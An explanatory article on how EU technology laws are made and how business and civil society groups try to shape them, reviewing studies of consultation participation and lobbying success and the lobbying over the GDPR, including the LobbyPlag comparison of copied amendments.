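# Industry and civil society influence on EU technology law, from public consultation to the AI Act

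## How an EU technology law is made and where outside interests can act on it

The European Union (EU) regulates technology through laws that apply in all 27 member states. These include the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, the Digital Services Act of 2022, which covers online platforms, and the AI Act of 2024, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of artificial intelligence. Companies, trade associations, campaign groups, academics and national authorities all try to shape these laws. They respond to the consultations that officials run before drafting, and keep lobbying while politicians negotiate the text. People in Brussels and political scientists have long disagreed about how much difference this makes, and for whom.

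The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the national governments, amend the proposal and must agree on an identical text before it becomes law. The procedure allows up to three readings, but according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, the two sides settle more than 85% of laws by the end of the first reading or the start of the second. Outside interests that want to change a proposal therefore have to secure the change early in the process.

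### From the first idea to the proposal

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. Heads of government, the Council, Parliament and, through a European Citizens' Initiative, a million or more signatories can ask for a proposal, but the Commission decides whether to write one. The Commission department in charge of the subject drafts the proposal. The early months of this work matter to outsiders because officials have not yet settled what the problem is or which remedies to compare.

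The first public sign of a planned law is usually a call for evidence, a short notice on the Commission's *Have Your Say* website. Officials use it to describe the problem, explain why the EU should act, outline the options and announce how they will consult, according to the European Commission's *Planning and proposing law*. Anyone can post a comment or attach a paper in any of the 24 official languages, and the comments appear online. A call normally stays open for four weeks, or twelve if a public consultation runs with it.

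A public consultation is a larger exercise in which anyone can answer a questionnaire and submit a position paper, normally over twelve weeks. Officials write the questions, which gives them some influence over the answers. A group can fill in the questionnaire, urge its members to do the same, and attach a long paper on whatever the questions left out. The Commission publishes the contributions and then a summary. Because respondents select themselves, a count of the answers does not reliably measure opinion among Europeans, or even within the industries concerned. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) sets out a plan to ask the public only once per initiative, through either a call for evidence or a questionnaire.

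Alongside these open channels, the Commission runs targeted consultations for invited or specialised groups, and holds workshops, small-business panels and meetings. Officials choose who takes part in these. The Commission also sets up expert groups and must keep a public list of them. Lobbyists declare their spending and interests in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbying organisations. Commissioners, their advisers and senior officials disclose their meetings with lobbyists, but neither these disclosures nor the register shows whether a meeting changed anything.

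When the Commission expects a proposal to have significant effects, it writes an impact assessment, a study of the options and their economic, social and environmental consequences. The assessment must also report what the consultations found. Groups supply cost estimates, surveys of their members or evidence of harm. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an independent panel inside the Commission, then gives the draft assessment an opinion that is positive, positive with reservations, or negative. In principle the proposal cannot go ahead without a positive opinion. Outsiders normally see neither the assessment nor the opinion until the Commission has adopted the proposal.

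Other departments comment on the proposal in a final internal round, and the commissioners then adopt it as a body. Drafts often leak during this round, and lobbyists act on the leaks. On adoption, the Commission publishes the legal text, an explanatory memorandum, the impact assessment and the Board's opinion, and the public has eight weeks to comment. Scholars often use the proposal as the baseline for measuring what a group later gained or lost.

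### Parliament, the Council and the trilogue

Parliament sends the proposal to a committee. One of the political groups appoints a rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's report and acts as its spokesperson on the proposal. Each of the other groups names a shadow rapporteur, who coordinates that group's amendments, according to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*. Lobbyists cannot table amendments themselves, so they look for a member willing to sign one and may supply finished wording.

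Parliament's work on a law is well documented by EU standards. According to its page *Ongoing legislative procedures*, anyone can download documents from an online archive called the Legislative Observatory, including the rapporteur's draft and the amendments from committee and from plenary, the full assembly. An amendment carries the names of the members who tabled it, but it need not show whether someone else wrote the text.

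In the Council, a working party of national experts examines the technical details of the text, and the member states' ambassadors, meeting as Coreper, discuss the politically sensitive points. The government holding the rotating presidency drafts the compromises. Ministers may then adopt a "general approach", which shows Parliament where the Council is heading but, as the Council of the EU notes, does not replace its formal first-reading position. Outside groups try to influence the Council mainly through the national ministries that instruct the experts and through each state's mission in Brussels. The Council's document register contains published general approaches, but it is a much poorer guide to what each government argued during negotiations.

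Parliament and the Council do not put their own amendments through the tests that the Commission's draft has to pass. In 2016, both promised to assess the effects of their substantial amendments when they considered this appropriate and necessary. According to the European Commission, Parliament did so in some cases but has stopped, and the Council never has. The Commission is not a neutral source, since the amendments are to its own drafts. Still, the lack of assessment lets lobbyists bring back a clause that was rejected in the impact assessment, as an amendment without a study of its effects.

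Parliament and the Council must then agree on a single text. They usually do this in trilogues, closed meetings with the Commission that the EU treaties do not explicitly provide for. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 973 trilogues in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, the committee chair or a vice-chair presides over it, and shadow rapporteurs may join. The presidency represents the Council. Parliament's team works from a mandate, most often the committee's report. Other members can force a plenary vote on a committee's mandate, but in 2019–2024 they challenged 20 out of 187 and lost every time. The committee vote is therefore the more important one for lobbyists to influence.

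Trilogue negotiators work from a "four-column document", which has a column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise so far. Staff handle technical points between the political meetings, though Del Monte notes that the line between technical and political is not always clear. Outside groups do not take part in trilogues, but they can brief the people who do, which is easier for groups whose contacts share the current fourth column with them.

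Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of the talks, though its negotiators must report back to the committee after each meeting. In case T-540/15, the EU's General Court considered that these reports did not make up for the lack of transparency, because there were no detailed and uniform minutes.

A trilogue deal is provisional until Parliament and the Council approve it. Members of Parliament can still propose amendments in plenary, but adopting even one would reopen the negotiation with the Council, so in practice they accept or reject the whole deal. A group that dislikes the deal can do little except lobby for rejection. The votes are public, and the final text appears in the EU's Official Journal.

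### Guidelines and technical standards

Lobbying continues after adoption because a technology law leaves much undecided. The Commission writes guidelines on how to interpret the law. These are not legally binding, but a company unsure of its duties will look there first. The Commission chooses how to consult outsiders on the guidelines, and it publishes the final version. Some laws also empower the Commission to add binding detail through "delegated" or "implementing" acts, and it normally posts drafts of these for four weeks of public comment.

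Private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations, write technical standards at the Commission's request. These standards turn a legal duty, such as keeping a system secure, into specifications that an engineer can test. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Committees of experts write the standards, so an outside group needs someone with the time and technical knowledge to sit on a committee, and usually the backing of a national standards organisation. The national organisations put drafts out for comment before the final vote, but the committees' discussions are closed.

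### What a Parliament resolution can and cannot do

Parliament also adopts non-binding resolutions on subjects where no proposal exists. These are not among the EU legal acts listed in Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, of which regulations, directives and decisions are binding. *Atypical acts*, a summary on the EU's online law database, EUR-Lex, groups them with white papers and Commission guidelines, as instruments that grew out of practice and whose use is generally political. They differ from the "legislative resolutions" by which Parliament votes on a proposal, which are a step in making the law. The Commission can still learn from a non-binding resolution what a majority might later support, and lobbyists can cite it.

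Article 225 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) gives one kind of resolution more weight. Parliament may request a proposal from the Commission by a majority of all its members (361 of 720, regardless of how many vote). The Commission may refuse, but it must give its reasons.

In March 2026, the European Parliament (2026) approved a revised agreement with the Commission that adds deadlines. The Commission has committed to answering an Article 225 request within three months. It must then present a proposal within a year, include it in the next annual work programme, or explain in detail why it will do neither. For other resolutions, it must report to Parliament in writing, normally within three months, on what it has done about specific requests. Parliament has asked for more than this, and in its press release *Time for Parliament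 to have a direct right of legislative initiative*, the rapporteur Paulo Rangel argued for a general right to initiate laws and suggested that the treaties might be changed for that purpose alone.

### Who the outside interests are

*Interest Groups in Public Policy* (Varone and Eichenberger, 2023) defines an interest group as an organisation that defends the interests of one part of society. Business groups, which include single companies and the associations that represent them, fit this definition easily. So do civil society groups, which are non-profit organisations that speak for a cause or for the public, such as digital-rights and consumer groups. Trade unions also fit, though studies differ on which category to put them in. Universities and individual citizens answer consultations too, but they are not interest groups in the usual sense.

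Public authorities are harder to classify. A national government can answer a consultation like anyone else, then vote on the law in the Council. Police authorities are part of the state, but they have their own interest in a law that would restrict tools they would use, such as facial recognition. They can make their case through their interior ministry, which helps shape the government's position in the Council, so they may have little need for the channels that companies and campaign groups use. The Commission's consultation statistics count public authorities as a separate category. Anyone who divides the field into only "industry" and "civil society" leaves them out, and may then credit a company with something a ministry obtained.

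### Taking part, getting in, getting one's way

People who argue about lobbying often confuse five concepts. Participation is taking part in the lawmaking process, for instance by answering a consultation. Access is contact with decision-makers, which researchers usually measure by counting meetings. Preference attainment is how close the decision comes to what a group asked for, whatever the cause. Influence is a change in the decision that would not have happened without the group. Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve the regulated industry at the expense of the public they were meant to serve.

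A hypothetical case shows how participation, access, preference attainment, influence and capture differ. The Commission plans a law on doorbell cameras, whose makers can currently keep footage for as long as they like. The makers' association asks for a thirty-day limit. It answers the public consultation and hears nothing more, so it has participated without gaining access. It then gains access through four meetings with officials, but the proposal still sets the limit at seven days. After the trilogue the law allows thirty days, so the association has attained its preference. If the interior ministries had wanted thirty days from the start, so that police could ask for footage, and would have prevailed without help, the association had no influence. It did have influence if the ministries were indifferent and the rapporteur took the figure from the association's paper and got it into the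 law. Capture would require a law that favoured the makers at the expense of the people who buy the cameras or walk past them, so the term does not apply if the longer period also helps householders who return from three weeks' holiday to find they have been burgled.

The association gained twenty-three days compared with the Commission's proposal, but it ended up worse off than under the law already in force, which had no limit.

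*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) explains why influence is hard to establish. A group that fails to get what it wanted may still have been influential, because it held off a rival and prevented a worse outcome. It may also have shaped the text before the Commission published anything, in which case a researcher who looks only at the later stages will find little lobbying and wrongly conclude that the group had little influence. Officials may also anticipate how a powerful industry would respond and write the rule accordingly, without the industry having to contact them.

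Researchers can measure influence by comparing outcomes with what groups wanted. This can detect influence that nobody observed, but other causes are hard to rule out, and Dür expects the method to overestimate influence. Researchers can also trace a decision step by step through documents and interviews, but they are likely to underestimate influence this way because lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the evidence. Dür recommends combining the two methods, though he admits that the extra work means researchers cover fewer cases. Capture is even harder to establish, because anyone who alleges it also has to say what would have served the public, and the parties to a technology law seldom agree on that.

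## Studies of EU consultations: who takes part and who gets their way

Every answer to a public consultation is a dated record of what the respondent wanted before the Commission settled its proposal. Some political scientists count the respondents to see who takes part, while others compare the answers with the finished law to see who got their way. Companies and trade associations outnumber civil society groups in most of the counts, but they were less successful than those groups in one of the largest studies of outcomes.

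### Who takes part

Business groups account for a larger share of consultation responses than of the Brussels lobbying population. Rasmussen and Carroll (2014), in *Determinants of Upper-Class Dominance in the Heavenly Chorus*, compared the respondents to 220 online consultations from 2001 to 2010 with the organisations in the Transparency Register. Binderkrantz, Blom-Hansen and Senninger (2019), who summarise this work in *Countering Bias?*, point out that the comparison is limited because nobody knows how lopsided the register itself is. A consultation that mirrored it exactly could still favour business. Researchers also don't agree on what balanced participation would look like. A rule on tyres, for example, affects tyre makers more than most people, so one would expect to hear from them.

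The imbalance varies with the subject. Where a rule puts its costs on a few industries, those industries have much more reason to answer than most of the public. Technical difficulty matters too, as Røed and Hansen found in a 2018 study of more than 350 online consultations. They assume that groups weigh the costs of answering, such as paying consultants to get through a technical questionnaire, against the benefits, such as showing supporters that they are active on an issue. On this account, prominent issues should draw in a wider range of groups, but in their data this happened only where the consultation was less complex than average. On complex proposals, prominence didn't widen participation, which leaned towards business. EU technology laws tend to be both prominent and complex, so public attention may not even out the responses to them.

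Røed and Hansen suggest that the Commission could help by giving respondents more guidance and more explicit questions on complex files, since it currently offers more of both on simple ones. There is some dispute over whether the design of consultations has already reduced the imbalance. Adriana Bunea's 2017 study, as described by Binderkrantz and colleagues, examined stakeholders' responses when the Commission consulted them about its consultation practice in 2012 and 2014. She concluded that the Commission had created conditions that could reduce bias. Her evidence comes only from stakeholders who responded, so it probably underrepresents groups that don't take part in consultations.

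Binderkrantz and colleagues instead read the Commission's impact assessments for 368 major initiatives from 2011 to 2016, noting which consultation formats officials had used and which kinds of actor had taken part in each. Officials held an open online consultation in almost three out of four cases. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each kind of actor took part, by format.

| Format | Cases | Business groups | Civil society groups | Public authorities | Trade unions | Individual citizens |
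|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open online consultation | 225 | 90 | 66 | 92 | 20 | 66 |
| Stakeholder conference | 114 | 75 | 51 | 82 | 16 | 5 |
| Meeting with the responsible department | 175 | 61 | 34 | 66 | 14 | 0 |
| Online consultation by invitation | 21 | 81 | 24 | 48 | 24 | 5 |

Binderkrantz and colleagues infer that the Commission may be able to counteract business influence by choosing the right format. Their figures support only the weaker claim that both civil society groups and business appear more often in open consultations than in meetings. Civil society groups appear nearly twice as often, but the gap between them and business hardly changes (24 percentage points in open consultations, 26 in meetings). The measure also records only whether a type of actor was present, so a consultation with two hundred companies and one charity counts the same as one with equal numbers of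 each. The Commission's own officials wrote the reports, though Binderkrantz and colleagues found them generally trustworthy because they detailed dates, numbers and issues raised.

Who took part depended more on the subject of the law than on the consultation format. When a proposal regulated a specific business sector, business took part in 97% of cases and civil society groups in 61%. For general regulation not aimed at business, the figures were 76% and 74%. In most formats, public authorities took part about as often as business, or more often.

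### Gains, losses and the reference point

It is easier to measure who took part than who got their way. To measure the latter, researchers have to make positions comparable, usually by placing everyone on a line. Suppose the line runs from 0 to 100 and measures how strict a rule is. The law in force is at 10, the Commission's draft is at 60, and the final text after negotiation is at 50. Business wanted 20 and civil society wanted 90.

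Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, use a simple formula for a group's success:

success = |x − R| − |x − O|

Here x is what the group wanted, R is the reference point and O is the outcome. The vertical bars give the size of a distance, regardless of its direction. The formula measures preference attainment, in which a group succeeds if the outcome is closer to what it wanted than the reference point was.

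| | Wanted | Distance from law in force (10) | Distance from draft (60) | Distance from final text (50) | Success measured from draft | Success measured from law in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 20 | 10 | 40 | 30 | +10 | −20 |
| Civil society | 90 | 80 | 30 | 40 | −10 | +40 |

If the draft is the reference point, business has won and civil society has lost, but if the law in force is the reference point, the result is reversed. A researcher who used no reference point and compared only each side's distance from the final text would put business ahead again, at 30 points away against civil society's 40.

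Each of these calculations is correct, but the right baseline depends on the question. The draft is the right one for asking what happened during the negotiations, where lobbying may explain the ten-point change. The law in force is the right one for asking whether a group is better or worse off because the EU legislated. Using the draft has two drawbacks. Officials who expect to be bargained down may set it high, so that business seems to gain from concessions they had already planned for. And a study that starts at 60 misses any earlier lobbying that had persuaded the Commission to come down from 80.

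Dür and colleagues measure from what they call the reversion point, the rule that would apply if the negotiations failed. This is nearly always the law in force. Exceptions include laws that are about to expire, where failure would leave no rule.

### From word counts to winners

Applying such a formula requires knowing what each group wanted. Position papers are the obvious source, and Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith later used consultation submissions in this way to study AI. Because reading thousands of them takes a long time, Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen* ("The power of information"), used a computer for most of the work.

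Klüver began with 56 proposals that the Commission made between 2000 and 2008 after a public consultation on a preliminary document, such as a green or white paper. The consultations had drawn 4,871 submissions. She kept those from companies and membership organisations, and dropped any that were not in English or had fewer than 100 words, because the software needs texts of some length in a single language. That left 2,696 interest groups. She left out the EU's chemicals law, REACH, because more than 6,000 groups had responded to it and it would have taken more work than all the other proposals combined.

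She then cleaned the texts by removing numbers, punctuation, very common words and passages unrelated to the proposal, reducing the remaining words to their stems, and discarding stems that appeared in fewer than 15% of the documents in a consultation. A program called Wordfish placed the documents on a line based on how often each document used each word relative to the others. It assumes that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard statistical model for counting separate events. Papers with similar vocabularies land close together. In a consultation on car emissions, for instance, one cluster of papers might use "climate" and "health" often, while another uses "cost" and "competitiveness" more. Because the program doesn't take the meaning of words into account, the method relies on people who want different things also using different words.

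Klüver placed the Commission's preliminary draft, the formal proposal and the adopted law on the same line. For the proposal and the law she used Parliament's summaries, because legal drafting has its own vocabulary. She counted a group as successful if the outcome was closer to its position than the preliminary draft had been. She could not measure how much a group had gained, because Wordfish gives each debate the same average and spread, so distances cannot be compared across debates.

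She therefore uses the preliminary draft, not the law in force, as the reference point for judging both the Commission's formal proposal and the final law. In the worked example, if the draft at 60 were such a preliminary document, she would record a win for business and a loss for civil society.

Klüver found no systematic difference between types of group. She compared companies with "sectional" groups, which speak for one segment of society such as farmers or chemical firms, and with "cause" groups, which anyone who shares the aim can join. Neither kind did significantly better or worse than companies, either in the drafting of the proposal or in the negotiations that followed. Groups organised at European level did have an advantage over national ones while the Commission was drafting, with odds of success about 25% higher, but this disappeared once Parliament and the Council took over.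 (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

The side a group was on did matter. Klüver treated all the groups on the same side of the preliminary draft as one coalition, whether or not they worked together, and measured the information each coalition supplied by the total number of words. For each extra percentage point in a coalition's share of the words, its members' odds of success rose by 2.2% in the drafting stage and 1.8% in the negotiations. If a coalition's share went from 40% to 60%, its members' odds would rise by about half in the drafting stage. The length of a group's own paper made no difference. Large coalitions usually write more, so the result fits the common idea that larger coalitions have more influence, but Klüver tested the volume of information here, not the number of members.

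The 2,696 groups provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because the number of separate contests is closer to 56 than to 2,696. In all 42 debates that Klüver could follow through to an adopted law, the numbers of winners and losers either stay the same from one stage to the next or swap, as one would expect if each side won or lost as a block. A company and a charity on the same side would then always share the same result, and the type of group could matter only through which side groups of that type tend to join.

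### The dispute over Wordfish

Adriana Bunea and Raimondas Ibenskas (2015) doubted, in *Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups*, that automated text analysis worked at all on position papers, which they argued do not meet its assumptions. They estimated groups' positions in one consultation, on carbon dioxide emissions from cars, using both automated analysis and qualitative content analysis. The two sets of positions did not match well, and the two methods led to different findings about how successful the groups had been.

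Some of the problems come from preparing the texts. In the conference paper *To Wordfish or Not?*, Bunea objects that researchers have to discard substantive information and some respondents, and that they have artificially lengthened documents to meet the software's requirements. Losing respondents would matter in an EU consultation, where a study confined to English will leave out some of the smaller national groups that consultations are supposed to reach.

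In *The promises of quantitative text analysis in interest group research*, Klüver (2015) considered each objection to quantitative text analysis and concluded that none prevented scholars from using it successfully. In her earlier case study, hand coding and a second program had produced largely the same results as Wordfish. She had also asked groups who their allies and opponents were. Wordfish had put allies on the same side and opponents on the other for about 80% of the 347 groups she could check.

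That figure is respectable, but it still means that one group in five is put in the wrong place, and neither side's evidence settles the matter. Bunea and Ibenskas tested a single consultation, which may have been an awkward one. Klüver's checks show that the method usually gets a group's side right, which is easier than getting its exact position right, but her yes-or-no measure mostly needs only the side. Her finding that group type makes no difference is probably the more fragile of her two main results, because if the software misplaces groups more or less at random, the errors will tend to hide any real difference between companies and cause groups. A later article, *Estimating Interest Groups’ Policy Positions through Content Analysis* (Bunea and Ibenskas 2016), is less combative and advises researchers to choose a method that suits their question and their documents.

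### When business does worse

Dür and colleagues instead held 95 interviews, averaging 70 minutes, with Commission officials who had worked on 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010. For each proposal, the officials named up to three issues on which outsiders had disagreed. On each issue, they put the two most opposed groups at 0 and 100, then placed everyone else in between, along with the EU institutions, the final outcome and the reversion point. This produced 1,043 positions on 112 issues from 461 organisations, some of which had lobbied on several issues.

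One issue was how much rolling noise car tyres may make. Tyre and car manufacturers did not want the existing limits tightened, so their position on the scale was 0, the same as the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for every passenger car tyre, and their position was 100. The EU settled on limits between 70 and 74 decibels, depending on the width of the tyre, which the official placed at about 75 on the scale. By the formula, the manufacturers lost 75 points and the environmental groups gained 75.

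Few issues were so one-sided, but citizen groups, the study's term for civil society groups, also did better than business on average. On a scale from −100 to +100, citizen groups scored 25.2 and business scored −1.8. If only changes of more than five points are counted, 65% of citizen groups won and 12% lost, while 39% of business groups won and 44% lost. Business's gains and losses nearly balanced, so the difference comes mainly from how much citizen groups gained. The difference remained when Dür and colleagues controlled for other factors, such as a group's technical knowledge and its distance from the Commission's position. They found the same for single companies as for trade associations, and whether or not business was divided.

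Dür and colleagues attribute this to the kind of laws the Commission proposes. By 2008 the EU had already removed most of the barriers to its internal market, a programme that business liked, and new proposals mostly regulated how companies behave. Business was therefore defending the law in force, while citizen groups had the Commission and often Parliament on their side. More than a third of the business groups wanted exactly the reversion point. Such a group has nothing to gain, so it cannot score above zero however well it lobbies. The findings held when Dür and colleagues removed every group in that position, which suggests that the formula had not decided the result in advance.

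The choice of reference point matters much more. At the median (the middle value across all cases), the reversion point stood at 0, business at 27, the Council at 38, the outcome at 50, the Commission at 70, Parliament at 90 and citizen groups at 100. Measured from the reversion point, a business group in the median position gains 4 points and a citizen group gains 50. Measured from the Commission's position, the same business group gains 20 and the citizen group loses 20. These medians come from different issues, so the sums are only illustrative, but they suggest that a study of the same laws with the Commission's text as its baseline could well have reported that business wins. They also help explain why Klüver, who measures from a Commission draft, found no citizen-group advantage. The two studies differ in many other ways, including the years they cover, so the reference point is unlikely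 to be the whole explanation.

Business did better when there was little conflict between interest groups and when no citizen groups lobbied. On issues with less conflict than average, business gained 9.6 points and citizen groups gained 15.8. On issues with more conflict, business lost 8.7 points and citizen groups gained 28.1. After controlling for other factors, Dür and colleagues found no clear difference in success between business and citizen groups at low levels of conflict. On the 39 issues where no citizen groups lobbied, business gained 7.7 points on average.

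The other condition was a weak Parliament. In a few areas of EU law, Parliament only gives an opinion and the Council decides. This is called the consultation procedure and is unrelated to public consultations. Business gained 23.6 points under that procedure and citizen groups 14.1, while under the ordinary legislative procedure business lost 2.6 and citizen groups gained 30.8. After statistical controls, the two did equally well where Parliament was weak. Dür and colleagues think that citizen groups find it easier to reach elected members, who value grassroots support, and that business does better in small circles of officials and ministers. The main technology laws go through the ordinary procedure, so this evidence suggests they are not where business wins most easily, though that may not hold for the rules the Commission later adopts under those laws.

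How far to trust the main finding depends partly on which issues were in the sample. Dür and colleagues mostly chose proposals that at least two of five leading newspapers had mentioned, though they included six without applying this test. The test filters out trivial procedural measures but also some issues that matter and get little attention. They could not complete interviews for 55 of the initial 125 proposals, in some cases because nobody had lobbied. They also acknowledge that they cannot observe issues that business kept off the agenda. Their own results show business doing best on issues that get little attention, so a sample with more obscure rules might have shown it succeeding more often.

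The judgements also come from Commission officials, who took part in the events and may remember them in a flattering way. Dür and colleagues checked 251 of the positions against the groups' written submissions, which two people coded by hand, and agreement was high, at 0.87 on a measure where 1 is perfect. They did not similarly check where the officials had placed the outcome or the reversion point, and the formula uses both directly.

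### Comments that end up in the rules

The detailed regulations that the Commission adopts by itself allow an unusually clean comparison of the published draft, the comments and the adopted text, because officials agree a complete draft internally before they post it for comment. Logeart (2024) made this comparison for 482 regulations from 2015 to 2023 in *Does Access Mean Success?*

The regulations attracted 129,153 comments, 119,593 of them from individual citizens. Excluding citizens and anonymous contributors leaves 8,319 comments. Companies and business associations wrote 65% of these, while non-governmental, environmental and consumer organisations together wrote about 17%. Whether business appears to dominate a consultation can therefore depend on whether citizens' comments are counted.

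Logeart counted a comment as successful if its content turned up in the changes between the draft and the adopted text. She first searched for sequences of words that the comment shared with the altered passages, much as plagiarism software does. She also used GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, to judge whether the changes reflected the comment. The first method classed 29% of the 8,319 comments as successful, and the second 13%. Many of the successful comments Logeart read had obtained an exemption for the writer's own sector, and others had obtained a later starting date, in some cases by as much as ten years.

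This comparison starts from the Commission's draft, so it misses earlier lobbying, as Klüver's study does. It may miss more, because the draft has already been through the Commission's internal approval. On average, officials changed about 11% of the binding text after the comments came in, and they left 62 of the regulations unchanged.

The method of detecting success also affects who seems to do better. When Logeart measured success by shared wording and matched similar comments with each other, comments from non-governmental organisations had noticeably lower odds of success than comments from companies. There was no such difference when success was assessed using GPT-4. Companies may more often send in finished legal wording that officials can paste, while campaign groups describe what they want and leave the drafting to others. Older research on consultations is also divided. Logeart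 cites two studies of environmental consultations, by Bunea (2013) and Hermansson (2016), in which business did better than others, and the contrary result from Dür and colleagues.

She was mainly interested in access, so she matched the comments with the Commission's published records of meetings with commissioners, their advisers and its most senior officials. Organisations that had at least one such meeting before the regulation was adopted had 22% to 29% higher odds of success than similar commenters that had none. The difference in probability is modest. If a comment without access had a 13% chance of success, the upper figure would raise it to about 16%. The lowest of the four estimates falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Organisations with one to three meetings did no better than those with none, and the advantage appeared only at nine meetings or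 more.

Organisations that get many meetings probably differ from others in other ways too. They may employ better lawyers or know more. Logeart matched comments on features such as length, language and type of organisation, but she could not observe a reputation for being right. She therefore looked at what happened when a new Commission took office in December 2019. If meetings helped because organisations learned how the Commission works, that knowledge should have stayed useful after the people they had met left. She found an advantage for organisations whose contacts stayed on, and none for those whose contacts had gone. Meetings held around the time of the comment, when organisations would be most likely to pass on information about the draft, made no separate difference. She takes this as suggestive evidence that personal connections matter more than information, which fits poorly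 with Klüver's account of lobbying as a trade in expertise.

### Matching lobby papers to politicians' words

Parliament has no equivalent of the Commission's draft and comments, but its members speak and table amendments in public. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (*Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, 2023) compared position papers from the websites of 2,558 lobby organisations with 51,432 speeches and about 89,000 amendments from the 2014–2019 term. They used a language model to summarise the texts, turned each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for pairs of summaries with similar lists.

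Textual similarity alone was a poor guide to agreement. One speech in favour of the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, matched very closely with a paper that urged the Commission to reject it. Both discussed the same subject in much the same vocabulary. Suresh and colleagues added a second model to screen out pairs that contradicted each other. The example supports part of Bunea and Ibenskas's concern, since a method based only on word choice can fail to detect disagreement between people who use the same words.

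No list of true connections between lobbies and members exists to test such a method against, so Suresh and colleagues used retweets and published meetings as a stand-in. When a pair with such a tie was compared with a pair without one, the method scored the tied pair higher about three times out of four. Amendments were particularly good for identifying pairs that had met, while speeches were better for identifying pairs linked by retweets. This makes some sense, since retweets are public gestures, as speeches are, and lobbyists would want to see results in amendments.

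Broadly, environmental and social organisations matched members of the European Parliament on the left, and technology, pharmaceutical and farming organisations matched those on the right. This pattern is unsurprising, and it would appear even if lobbyists had never changed anyone's mind, because members may already hold these views and lobbyists may seek out members who agree with them. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge this and declined to publish individual pairs in case readers took them as proof of influence. Their study finds similar views but does not measure an outcome, so it has no reference point. It also leaves out individual companies, which rarely publish their own position papers.

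### Influence or luck

Following the political theorist Brian Barry, political scientists call it luck when a group gets what it wanted without having brought it about. Klüver admits that luck cannot be ruled out, as do Dür and colleagues, who argue, however, that if luck were all that mattered, success should not go systematically to one type of group.

The defence is not very convincing, because luck can be systematic. If the Commission likes to regulate for reasons of its own, as Dür and colleagues themselves argue, groups that favour regulation will keep winning whether or not anybody listens to them. A difference in success between business and citizen groups may therefore reflect the Commission's preference for new laws rather than the groups' influence.

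In one of their models, Dür and colleagues accounted for the institutions' own preferences by controlling for each group's distance from the Commission, the Council majority and the majority in Parliament, and business still did worse. But successful lobbying changes what those institutions want, so holding their positions fixed removes its effect from the results. Dür and colleagues left the Council and Parliament out of their main models for that reason. Without those controls, however, a group may look influential only because the institutions already agreed with it. More data of the same kind would not resolve this, because the data record where the institutions stood and not how they came to hold those positions.

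Logeart's comparison of drafts and final texts comes closer to showing influence, because it identifies changes officials made after a comment arrived. She treats the published draft as what the Commission would have adopted had nobody commented. But national experts also examine many of these regulations, and officials find their own mistakes, so a change that matches a comment might have been made anyway. Several organisations may also ask for the same change, and shared wording cannot show which of them was responsible.

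Ideally, a researcher would compare the same law with and without lobbying. The closest substitute is an event that changes a group's access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its case. The best example in these studies is the 2019 turnover in the Commission, but it is only a partial substitute. The people who stayed may have been more senior or more capable, and the organisations that had got to know them may have been better at choosing whom to meet.

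## Lobbying over data protection and platform laws, 2012 to 2022

The Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012 to replace a 1995 directive on the handling of personal data. Businesses lobbied against much of the proposal, and at first they appeared to be succeeding. In June 2013, while Parliament was still working on its position, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents on mass surveillance that implicated Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other American companies. Several political scientists have argued that the leaks saved the law, although the final text suited business better than this account suggests.

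Hildén (2019), in *The Politics of Datafication*, found that business groups dominated the consultations before the Commission's data protection proposal, but that the proposed text was closer to what civil society groups wanted. Laurer and Seidl (2020), in *Regulating the European data-driven economy*, argue that this was partly because institutions specific to data protection had strengthened its advocates inside the Commission.

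Business groups had far more money and staff than civil society groups, mainly because there were many more of them. Ruohonen (2019), in *David and Goliath*, compared organisations in the Transparency Register that declared an interest in privacy or data protection. The average business group had only slightly more resources than the average civil society group, but business groups had vastly more in total.

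### LobbyPlag and the copied amendments

Members of Parliament tabled nearly 4,000 amendments to the GDPR. In early 2013, data journalists and privacy activists, including the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, launched a website called LobbyPlag to find out where the wording came from. They collected 76 lobbying papers sent to members and compared them with the amendments word for word.

The results embarrassed a number of politicians. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying, reported in *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013) that 19 members had tabled amendments copied from industry, including text from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU). It put the British Conservative Malcolm Harbour first, with 14 such amendments. *Data Protection Regulation*, a briefing by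 the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, puts the copied share of his amendments at 25.45%, which means he tabled about 55 in total. The real share may be higher, because LobbyPlag had only leaked papers to compare against.

Harbour told The Independent that he had "consulted extensively". Other critics of the campaign pointed out that the privacy side copied too. LobbyPlag acknowledged that members had used text from privacy groups, and Hildén found that three Green members had copied extensively from European Digital Rights (EDRi), an umbrella organisation of digital-rights groups, and its Dutch member Bits of Freedom. One of the three, Eva Lichtenberger, answered that the two sides were not comparable because industry sent members hundreds of submissions and campaign groups sent far fewer.

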